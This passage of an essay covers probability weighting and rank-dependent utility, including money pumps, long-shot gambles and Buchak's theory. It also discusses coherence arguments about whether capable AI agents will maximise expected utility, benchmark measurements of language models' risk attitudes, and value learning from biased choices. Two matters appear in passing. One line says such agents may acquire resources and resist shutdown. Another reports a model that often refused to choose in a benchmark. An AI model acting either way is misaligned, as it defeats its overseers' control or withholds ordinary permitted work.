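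This argument is strong against an agent that keeps to a plan only because it made one. It is weaker against Machina's agent, whose preferences when it chooses already take account of the risk it ran, so it does not act against them. Gustafsson must say that such preferences are irrational, which is close to the point in dispute.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends weighting as part of rationality. Briggs (2015), reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, stresses that Buchak's theory is a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. Expected utility allows an agent two attitudes: how much it values outcomes and how likely it thinks they are. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds a third, how much the agent cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. The formula is rank-dependent utility. It uses the agent's own degrees of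 belief as the probabilities and does not treat gains and losses separately.

Buchak's example is Rhoda, who weights a probability p as p². This is Prelec's two-parameter curve with α = 1 and β = 2, so Rhoda shows no common-ratio effect and neither of the pumps above works on her. She still violates independence. With payoffs in units of utility, she prefers a sure 50 to a coin toss that pays 150 or nothing, which she values at 37.5. But she prefers a gamble with a half chance of 150 and a half chance of the coin toss, which she values at 84.4, to one with a half chance of 150 and a half chance of the sure 50, which she values at 75. Gustafsson's pump can use this reversal in the same way.

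Buchak holds that an agent like Rhoda can be rational over time, whether it looks ahead or keeps to its plans. Rachael Briggs disputes this for agents that look ahead, and Gustafsson's money pump supports the objection. Briggs also points out that for Rhoda the parts of a gamble have no fixed value of their own, so she cannot break a decision into smaller ones as easily as an expected-utility maximiser can.

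Richard Pettigrew's objection concerns accuracy. Suppose Rhoda can take a sure 50, bet on heads or bet on tails, where a winning bet pays 100 and a losing bet pays nothing. She values each bet at 25, while an expected-utility maximiser values each at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors in her valuations of the two bets add up to 6,250, against 5,000 for the maximiser. Buchak replies that although another set of estimates is better in every case, Rhoda does not choose an act that is worse in every case.

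A different problem, raised by Thoma (2019) in *Risk aversion and the long run*, is that Buchak's theory recommends approximately what expected utility does if agents evaluate courses of action that extend over time, as many theorists think they should. For example, Rhoda values one coin toss that pays 100 or nothing at 25, half its expected value. But she values 100 independent tosses, taken as a single gamble, at about 4,720, or 47 per toss, because the total is very likely to be near 5,000. An agent that avoids exploitation by committing itself to long plans may therefore behave much like an expected-utility maximiser, except when one gamble is large compared with everything else it will face.

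### Long shots

Prelec's curve also has trouble with very unlikely prizes, even when no one is trying to exploit the agent. The St. Petersburg gamble is the lottery behind Bernoulli's proposal, with prizes that keep doubling without limit. Expected utility gives it a finite value if utility is logarithmic, or if v(x) = x^r for any r below 1. At r = 0.5, the gamble is worth about $5.83.

With rank-dependent weights, each step from $2^(n−1) to $2^n adds the rise in v multiplied by the weighted chance of winning $2^n or more, which is 2^−(n−1). On Prelec's curve, the contribution of step n (from the second on) is

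(1 − 2^−r) · exp(r·n·ln 2 − β·((n−1)·ln 2)^α)

The first term in the exponent grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only like n^α, with α below 1. For any r above 0, the first term therefore eventually exceeds the second by an ever larger margin, so the contributions grow without limit and their total is infinite. With r = 0.5, α = 0.65 and β = 1, the twentieth step adds about 1.4 and the fortieth about 61.

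With Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the gamble's value is finite as long as r is below γ, because the curve falls like p^γ for small p. Their own estimates (r = 0.88 and γ = 0.61) do not meet that condition. The three-piece curve of al-Nowaihi and Dhami makes the value finite, because its lowest section has α above 1 and the weights there fall faster than any power of p. A value function with an upper limit also makes it finite. An agent with Prelec's curve and a power value function, however, would pay any finite sum for the gamble.

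Gambles that exist in practice can also harm an agent that weights probabilities. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack studied naive agents, who do not realise that their preferences will change. Their argument starts with single gambles. If weighting is strong enough relative to loss aversion, some small gamble with a rare large prize is attractive at every level of wealth, even when it loses money on average. Prelec's function meets this condition for all parameter values that give it the usual inverse-S shape.

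An agent with α = 0.65 for both gains and losses, who values money linearly but counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains, is offered a gamble with a 1% chance of winning a prize and a 99% chance of losing $1. The gamble would be fair with a prize of $99, but the agent accepts it for any prize above about $32.

In a casino, an agent can build such a gamble out of ordinary bets by planning to stop after a small loss or a large win. After the small loss, a new plan of the same kind looks attractive, so the agent keeps gambling. In Ebert and Strack's continuous-time model, it never stops, and in a casino with unfavourable odds it almost surely goes bankrupt. For the same reason, it never exercises a profitable option to invest. Even a strongly risk-loving expected-utility maximiser stops if the odds are bad enough and the variance is small.

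The result depends on what the agent can bet on. If only a few large, even-odds bets remain, it can no longer build a gamble with a rare large prize, and it stops. Bets on a single roulette number are enough to keep it playing. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a naive agent can stop voluntarily if it is also allowed to decide by chance, for example by tossing a coin.

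An agent that foresees its inconsistency but cannot commit itself goes to the opposite extreme. Ebert and Strack's *Never, Ever Getting Started* shows that, under the empirically relevant versions of prospect theory, such an agent never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gain. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) gives an example in which a single round of this foresight turns an agent that never stops into one that stops at once. Neither prediction looks like ordinary human behaviour. Ebert and Strack acknowledge that a pure prospect-theory model may be a straw man when applied to very small probabilities.

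An agent that can commit to a plan does better than one that cannot. *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) models a gambler who makes repeated $1 bets, each with a probability p of winning that is below one half. In one example, which uses a power function as the weighting curve, the gambler enters when p = 0.49 and follows a plan that ends after 5.3 rounds on average, but refuses to play when p = 1/3.

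Hu and Zhou also give a condition under which the best plan has a finite value. Tversky and Kahneman's curve meets it, but Prelec's with α = 0.5 does not, and Hu and Zhou warn that the problem may then have no proper solution. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, however, and a direct bound shows that the best plan still has a finite value under Prelec's curve. The chance of ever being n dollars ahead in such a game is (p/(1−p))^n. On Prelec's curve the weights of these chances have a finite sum, and each further dollar adds only a limited amount of value. The St. Petersburg gamble differs because its prizes double at every step.

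### Whether capable AI agents would come to maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI risk have used exploitation arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with someone whose circular preferences among cities lead them to waste time and money on taxi rides. Yudkowsky presents this as one case of a large family of "coherence theorems", in which avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour implies some kind of consistency. Together, the theorems are supposed to single out expected utility. Others have concluded that sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, because they would not make such mistakes. This matters for safety because such agents may tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

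Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem proves an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losing strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losing strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments support a stronger conclusion, but only with extra assumptions that may be false.

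Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with such gaps in its preferences could switch from one option to another and end up with something worse than it started with. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under certain assumptions, including foresight, this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

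A Prelec agent is a useful test of this argument because its preferences over gambles are complete. They are also transitive and continuous, and they respect dominance. The only von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom they violate is independence. Thornley's policy would protect the agent from the original money pump, but after giving up a 25% chance of 3,000, the agent would later have to refuse the sure 2,980, even though it would then prefer the 2,980 by 2,980 to 2,736. It could refuse without acting against its preferences only if it let past risks count, as Machina's agent does.

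In the discussion of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic offered a simple coherence theorem. If an agent puts a price on every move between possible worlds, and no sequence of moves back to the start makes it pay overall, then its preferences contain no cycles. The critic argued that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that a short statement of a theorem in English always leaves out some conditions. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it establishes only the absence of cycles. The Prelec agent supports this reply, since its preferences among gambles contain no cycles but no utility function over the prizes can reproduce them. Another commenter thought that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. But even a perfect defence of completeness would not be enough against a Prelec agent without a separate argument for independence.

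Yudkowsky's argument has some force against this agent. A naive version loses to the first money pump, and a sophisticated version that cannot commit itself to a plan loses to Gustafsson's. But a designer or a training process could remove the weakness by making the agent weight probabilities linearly, which would make it an expected-utility maximiser. They could also remove it without producing an expected-utility maximiser, by making the agent evaluate whole plans and keep to them.

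Grace (2021) argues more modestly, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that coherence arguments imply a pressure toward such behavior, not a certainty of it. The strength of that pressure depends on how often an agent meets an exploiter and how hard it is to commit. A prediction about real AI systems needs these facts, but Gustafsson's argument does not, because it counts preferences as irrational if they force the agent into a loss in at least one possible situation.

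### Weighting measured in language models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, what explanation they asked for, and whether they stated the probabilities or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They asked each model ten times in each condition and fitted a version of prospect theory with a weighting parameter γ, where 1 means no distortion and values near 0 mean strong overweighting of small probabilities.

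The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with an agent that maximises expected payoff (γ = 1 and a linear value function). Conversational models had correlations below 0.5 with that agent, and their choices changed with the order and framing of the options. Neither group was close to the human participants, whose highest correlation with a leading model was 0.42. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained most of the difference between the groups. Because three pairs of gambles are few for estimating a whole curve, the split between the groups is better supported than any particular value of γ.

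Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In one test, they gave OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. They attribute the trend to newer models calculating expected values. Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so risk-averse that it often refused to choose.

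Mikaelson and colleagues point out that these results do not rule out probability weighting, because all their gambles had even odds. A Prelec agent with α = 0.65 and linear value would value the 20-token gamble at 9.1 tokens. It would choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but not over a sure 10, so it could appear risk-neutral in this test. Its heavy overweighting of very small probabilities would show only in a test that included them.

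Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for exploitable choices more directly. They had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models were almost perfectly transitive and almost never chose a dominated investment, so a money pump that relies on circular preferences would rarely work on them. But moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly inferior one, changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another, and this could change their choice when they were nearly indifferent. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely, so a developer can set a model's attitude to risk directly, at least for this kind of choice.

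## Learning what people value from choices that weight probabilities

Value learning, also called reward inference, means inferring what people want from their behaviour so that a machine can act on it. In one common version, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine searches for a reward function that would explain what a person does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation. In other methods, people compare pairs of options. All these methods need a model of how wants lead to choices, usually expected utility, often with some random error.

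### The error from assuming expected utility

Suppose a person values money linearly, so v(x) = x, and weights probabilities by Prelec's one-parameter curve with α = 0.65. A learner assumes expected utility with u(x) = x^r and tries to find r from the person's certainty equivalents. For a simple prospect (x, p), the person's certainty equivalent is x·exp(-(-ln p)^α), while the learner's model implies x·p^(1/r). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

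r = (-ln p)^(1-α)

The exponent should describe the person's attitude to money, but it changes with the probability in the question.

| Chance of winning 100 | Person's certainty equivalent | Inferred exponent r | Learner's prediction for a 50% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 1.71 | 66.6 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 0.88 | 45.5 |
| 90% | 79.3 | 0.45 | 21.8 |

A learner that saw only long shots would infer that the person loves risk, and would turn down a sure 60 on their behalf to toss a coin for 100. A learner that saw only near-certainties would take a sure 25 over the same coin toss. The person would choose the opposite in both cases. Given data from many probabilities, the learner would settle on a compromise exponent that fits neither the long shots nor the near-certainties, and would probably treat the misfit as noise.

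The mistake also affects decisions that involve no risk. For this person, a second 100 is worth the same as the first. If the learner treats u as the worth of money, an exponent of 0.45 implies that the second 100 is worth only 37% as much as the first, and an exponent of 1.71 implies that it is worth more than twice as much.

### Experiments with simulated people

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error with Prelec's formula. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and chooses from seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. The researchers ran each action 50 times per scene to get a distribution of outcomes, which they scored on five features, including progress and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some users followed expected utility and others followed cumulative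 prospect theory.

When the simulated users weighted probabilities, a learner that assumed expected utility kept making worse choices than one that fitted the prospect-theory parameters along with the reward. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because the extra parameters only made learning less efficient. The results are preliminary and involve no human subjects. The test also favoured the prospect-theory learner, which had the same kind of model as the simulated users. These users are less typical than they look, because Tung and colleagues put Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of 0.61 and 0.69 into Prelec's formula, although those numbers came from fitting a different curve.

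In earlier work on a wider range of biases, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 10 states, two actions per state and 64 possible reward functions. A learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs about the reward. If it wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise, its beliefs could end up worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming noisy rationality.

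A learner that knew the bias exactly could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. This happened for every type of bias except "Prospect Bias". People who want different things may act the same way if they are rational but differently if they are biased. In a driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake.

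Prospect Bias changes only the rewards, by compressing large ones and magnifying losses. It does not weight probabilities, despite its name. The bias closest to probability weighting is "Illusion of Control", which raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. Every action in the random environments had two possible outcomes, so a probability p gets the weight p^n/(p^n + (1-p)^n), a standard inverse-S curve when n is below 1. One of the most informative settings was n = 0.1, an extreme distortion that treats a 1% chance as 39%, so the result does not show that ordinary human weighting makes people easier to learn from.

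In 2020, Minae Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, including its probability weighting, to predict how people would act around robots. In their user studies, it did better than a noisy-rational model. In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied errors in the human model more generally. They proved that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but also gave conditions under which the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model.

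KTO, a 2024 method by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, also uses prospect theory to train language models, based on outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. It keeps the theory's reference point and a value function that flattens as gains and losses grow, and it allows different weights for good and bad outputs. However, it leaves out the probability weighting function, so it does not correct the error in the table above.

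### Why the right model is not enough

Even if a learner assumes Prelec's curve and a power value function v(x) = x^σ, it cannot recover β and σ separately from simple prospects, which determine only the ratio β/σ. For example, suppose Ann and Ben both have α = 0.65, but Ann has σ = β = 1 and Ben has σ = β = 0.5. They will give the same answer to every question about a simple prospect, and both will value a 50% chance of 100 at 45.5.

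Ann and Ben value a gamble with two prizes differently. For a coin toss between 100 and 25, Ann's value is 25 + 0.455·75, or about 59. Ben gives the better prize a weight of 0.674, and his value function assigns 10 to the prize of 100 and 5 to the prize of 25. His total is 5 + 0.674·5 = 8.37, which is equivalent to about 70 in money.

The difference matters most if the system is meant to correct the weighting. With the stated probabilities in place of the weights, a 50% chance of 100 is worth 50 to Ann and 25 to Ben, although both originally valued it at 45.5. For the coin toss between 100 and 25, the correction raises Ann's value from 59 to 62.5 and lowers Ben's from 70 to about 56. A system with data only on simple prospects cannot determine even whether the correction should raise or lower a person's valuation.

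### Borrowing estimates from other people

A system with little data on a person could start from population averages. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The mean sensitivity parameter was 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.66 to 0.70), where 1 means no distortion. The mean height of the curve was close to neutral. They estimate a 99.2% probability that a new study of the same kind would find a sensitivity below 1.

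The 0.68 combines estimates from several weighting curves, so it is not strictly an estimate of Prelec's α. About 40% of the estimates used one of Prelec's two formulas, another 35% used Tversky and Kahneman's curve, and a quarter used a "linear in log-odds" curve, w(p) = δp^γ/(δp^γ + (1-p)^γ). Imai and colleagues treat the sensitivity parameters of all these curves as comparable. Prelec's two-parameter curve and the log-odds curve differ noticeably only at extreme probabilities, which experiments rarely include. Tversky and Kahneman's curve cannot be converted into either of them, but its sensitivity parameter usually takes similar values. Studies using Prelec's one-parameter form gave values about 0.08 lower than studies using the log-odds curve.

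This is a reasonable approximation in the middle of the range, but it fails for rare events. With a sensitivity of 0.68 and neutral height, Prelec's curve gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.059, while the log-odds curve gives it 0.042. For a one-in-a-million chance, the weights are 0.0026 and 0.00008, a thirtyfold difference. If a system used the meta-analysis's value of 0.68 to judge how much people care about a very unlikely disaster, its estimate would depend mainly on which formula it used.

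Estimates of sensitivity also vary with the method used to elicit choices. Experiments that found certainty equivalents from lists of sure amounts gave sensitivities 0.17 lower than those that used simple choices between two options. On Prelec's curve, a drop from 0.68 to 0.51 raises the weight of a 1% chance from 0.059 to 0.113. The method was the best predictor of the estimates, but all the recorded features of the studies together explained only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity. Imai and colleagues warn that the studies may have differed in other ways, though they cite a direct experiment that supports a causal effect. A system that learns from pairwise comparisons should at least not use parameters estimated from lists of sure amounts.

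All these estimates come from experiments that stated the probabilities. When people learn the probabilities by sampling, many studies find the opposite curve, in which people underweight rare events. This may be partly because they never see those events. Someone who samples an option 20 times has an 82% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time. The choices of people who miss it reflect a false belief about the option as well as any probability weighting.

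This seriously complicates inference from everyday behaviour, since people learn most everyday risks from experience. If α were 1.2, the learner that assumes expected utility would infer an exponent of 0.74 from 1% chances and 1.57 from 90% chances. Its errors would be in the opposite direction from those in the table, so a fixed correction for inverse-S weighting would make them worse.

### A preference to respect or a mistake to correct

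A system acting for someone should apply their weighting function w if it expresses how they want to treat risk, and remove it if it is a mistake. Even a perfect estimate of w does not show which is the case.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for mistakes by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one version, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box drawn at random. As a "deterministic mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk cannot affect the value of the mirror, so any valuation other than $22.50 is an error.

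The main experiment had 184 online participants. On average, they showed the fourfold pattern even for mirrors, for example by overvaluing those with few winning boxes. The pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People who deviated more in one task also tended to deviate more in the other (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much apparent probability weighting is a response to the difficulty of valuing a complicated object, and that welfare analysis should not accommodate it.

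Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn writes on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the participants across the experiments made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Many answers were also incoherent, with 21% of participants valuing a worse prospect above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

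Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks amounts at random between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 and too little for a 90% chance. If the same people are careless in both tasks, their errors will also be correlated.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were there to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as they got feedback. The reply also shows that the pattern disappears only in the median valuations. Among participants who made no training errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of individual deviations were in that direction. Some error therefore remains, but its cause is unclear, because random answers would also pull the mean towards the middle of the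 scale.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky already wrote in 1979 that their decision weights must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the theory on general principles of perception. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain probability weighting rather than replacing it. Wakker also points to a 2001 method, developed with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, for removing the weighting from measured preferences to get closer to what people really want. A value learner would need this correction, but it assumes that the weighting is irrational.

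### Three tests for mistakes

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting "improvable" choices. A choice is improvable if a helper who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could perfectly work out the best option would choose differently. Their main experiment had 999 participants, and follow-ups brought the total to more than 4,000. They studied the common-ratio effect and aversion to small risks, so their results bear on probability weighting only indirectly. They measured the common-ratio effect as the percentage-point drop in the share of safe choices when both chances of winning were cut to a fifth.

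| Test | Evidence from the common-ratio effect | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Did people describe the options correctly? | 15 points with correct descriptions, 8 with errors | Misunderstanding does not explain the effect |
| Were they confident in their choice? | 19 points at higher confidence, -15 at low confidence | The effect's absence is the mistake |
| Does the pattern appear without risk? | 17 points with risk, 14 without | The effect is a mistake |

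The third test is the one Oprea used, and Bernheim and colleagues traced most of its result to people who thought the riskless tasks involved risk. The false "common-ratio effect" was 23 points when participants described a riskless task as risky and 4 points when they did not. In another experiment, with a format close to Oprea's, reminders that there was no risk reduced the false effect to 2 points, while the effect in the risky tasks was 10 points.

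The confidence test has a different problem, because people can be unsure about a risky choice without thinking they chose wrongly. When they explained why they were unsure, the most common top reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly, as any gamble can. The first test is more reliable, but it missed about a quarter of the objective errors in the riskless tasks.

These results weaken the case for treating all probability weighting as error. They do not establish that it is a considered preference, since people may understand a gamble and still use a poor shortcut to value it. There is therefore good reason for a value learner to discount choices where the person misunderstood the options, but the remaining choices may also contain mistakes.

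### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that researchers cannot separate a person's values from their biases without further assumptions, however much behaviour they observe. The same actions fit someone who pursues their values perfectly and someone with the opposite values who always makes the worst choice by those values. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because absurd explanations like the second can be about as simple as the true one.

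Probability weighting gives a less absurd example. Ann may care only about the average amount of money she gets but misjudge probabilities. Or she may judge them correctly and care about risk in the way her curve describes, an attitude that Buchak's theory could count as rational. A two-prize gamble could distinguish Ann from Ben, but both explanations of Ann predict the same choice between every pair of gambles, so her choices can't show which is correct.

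Experiments on people have the same problem. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. An experimenter who tried to measure it would have to assume which biases affect the person's answers, and would not notice if that assumption was wrong. Bernheim and colleagues describe a similar limit in economics. They can test whether someone understands the options, but they ask what evidence could prove that a person who fully understands them and chooses carefully ought to want something else.

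The system's designers must therefore use something other than Ann's choices to decide which departures from expected utility count as mistakes. They could use her considered view of the weighting, for instance, but they would first have to assume that this view has more authority than her choices.

That decision matters more for some gambles than for others. For a 50% chance of 100, Ann's weighted value is 45.5 and the corrected value is 50, so the two accounts lead to different actions only if the sure alternative lies between those amounts. For a 1% chance of 1,000, the values are 67 and 10. A system offered a sure 30 instead should refuse if it respects Ann's weighting and accept if it corrects the weighting. Here, a system that does not know which account is right should ask her before acting.
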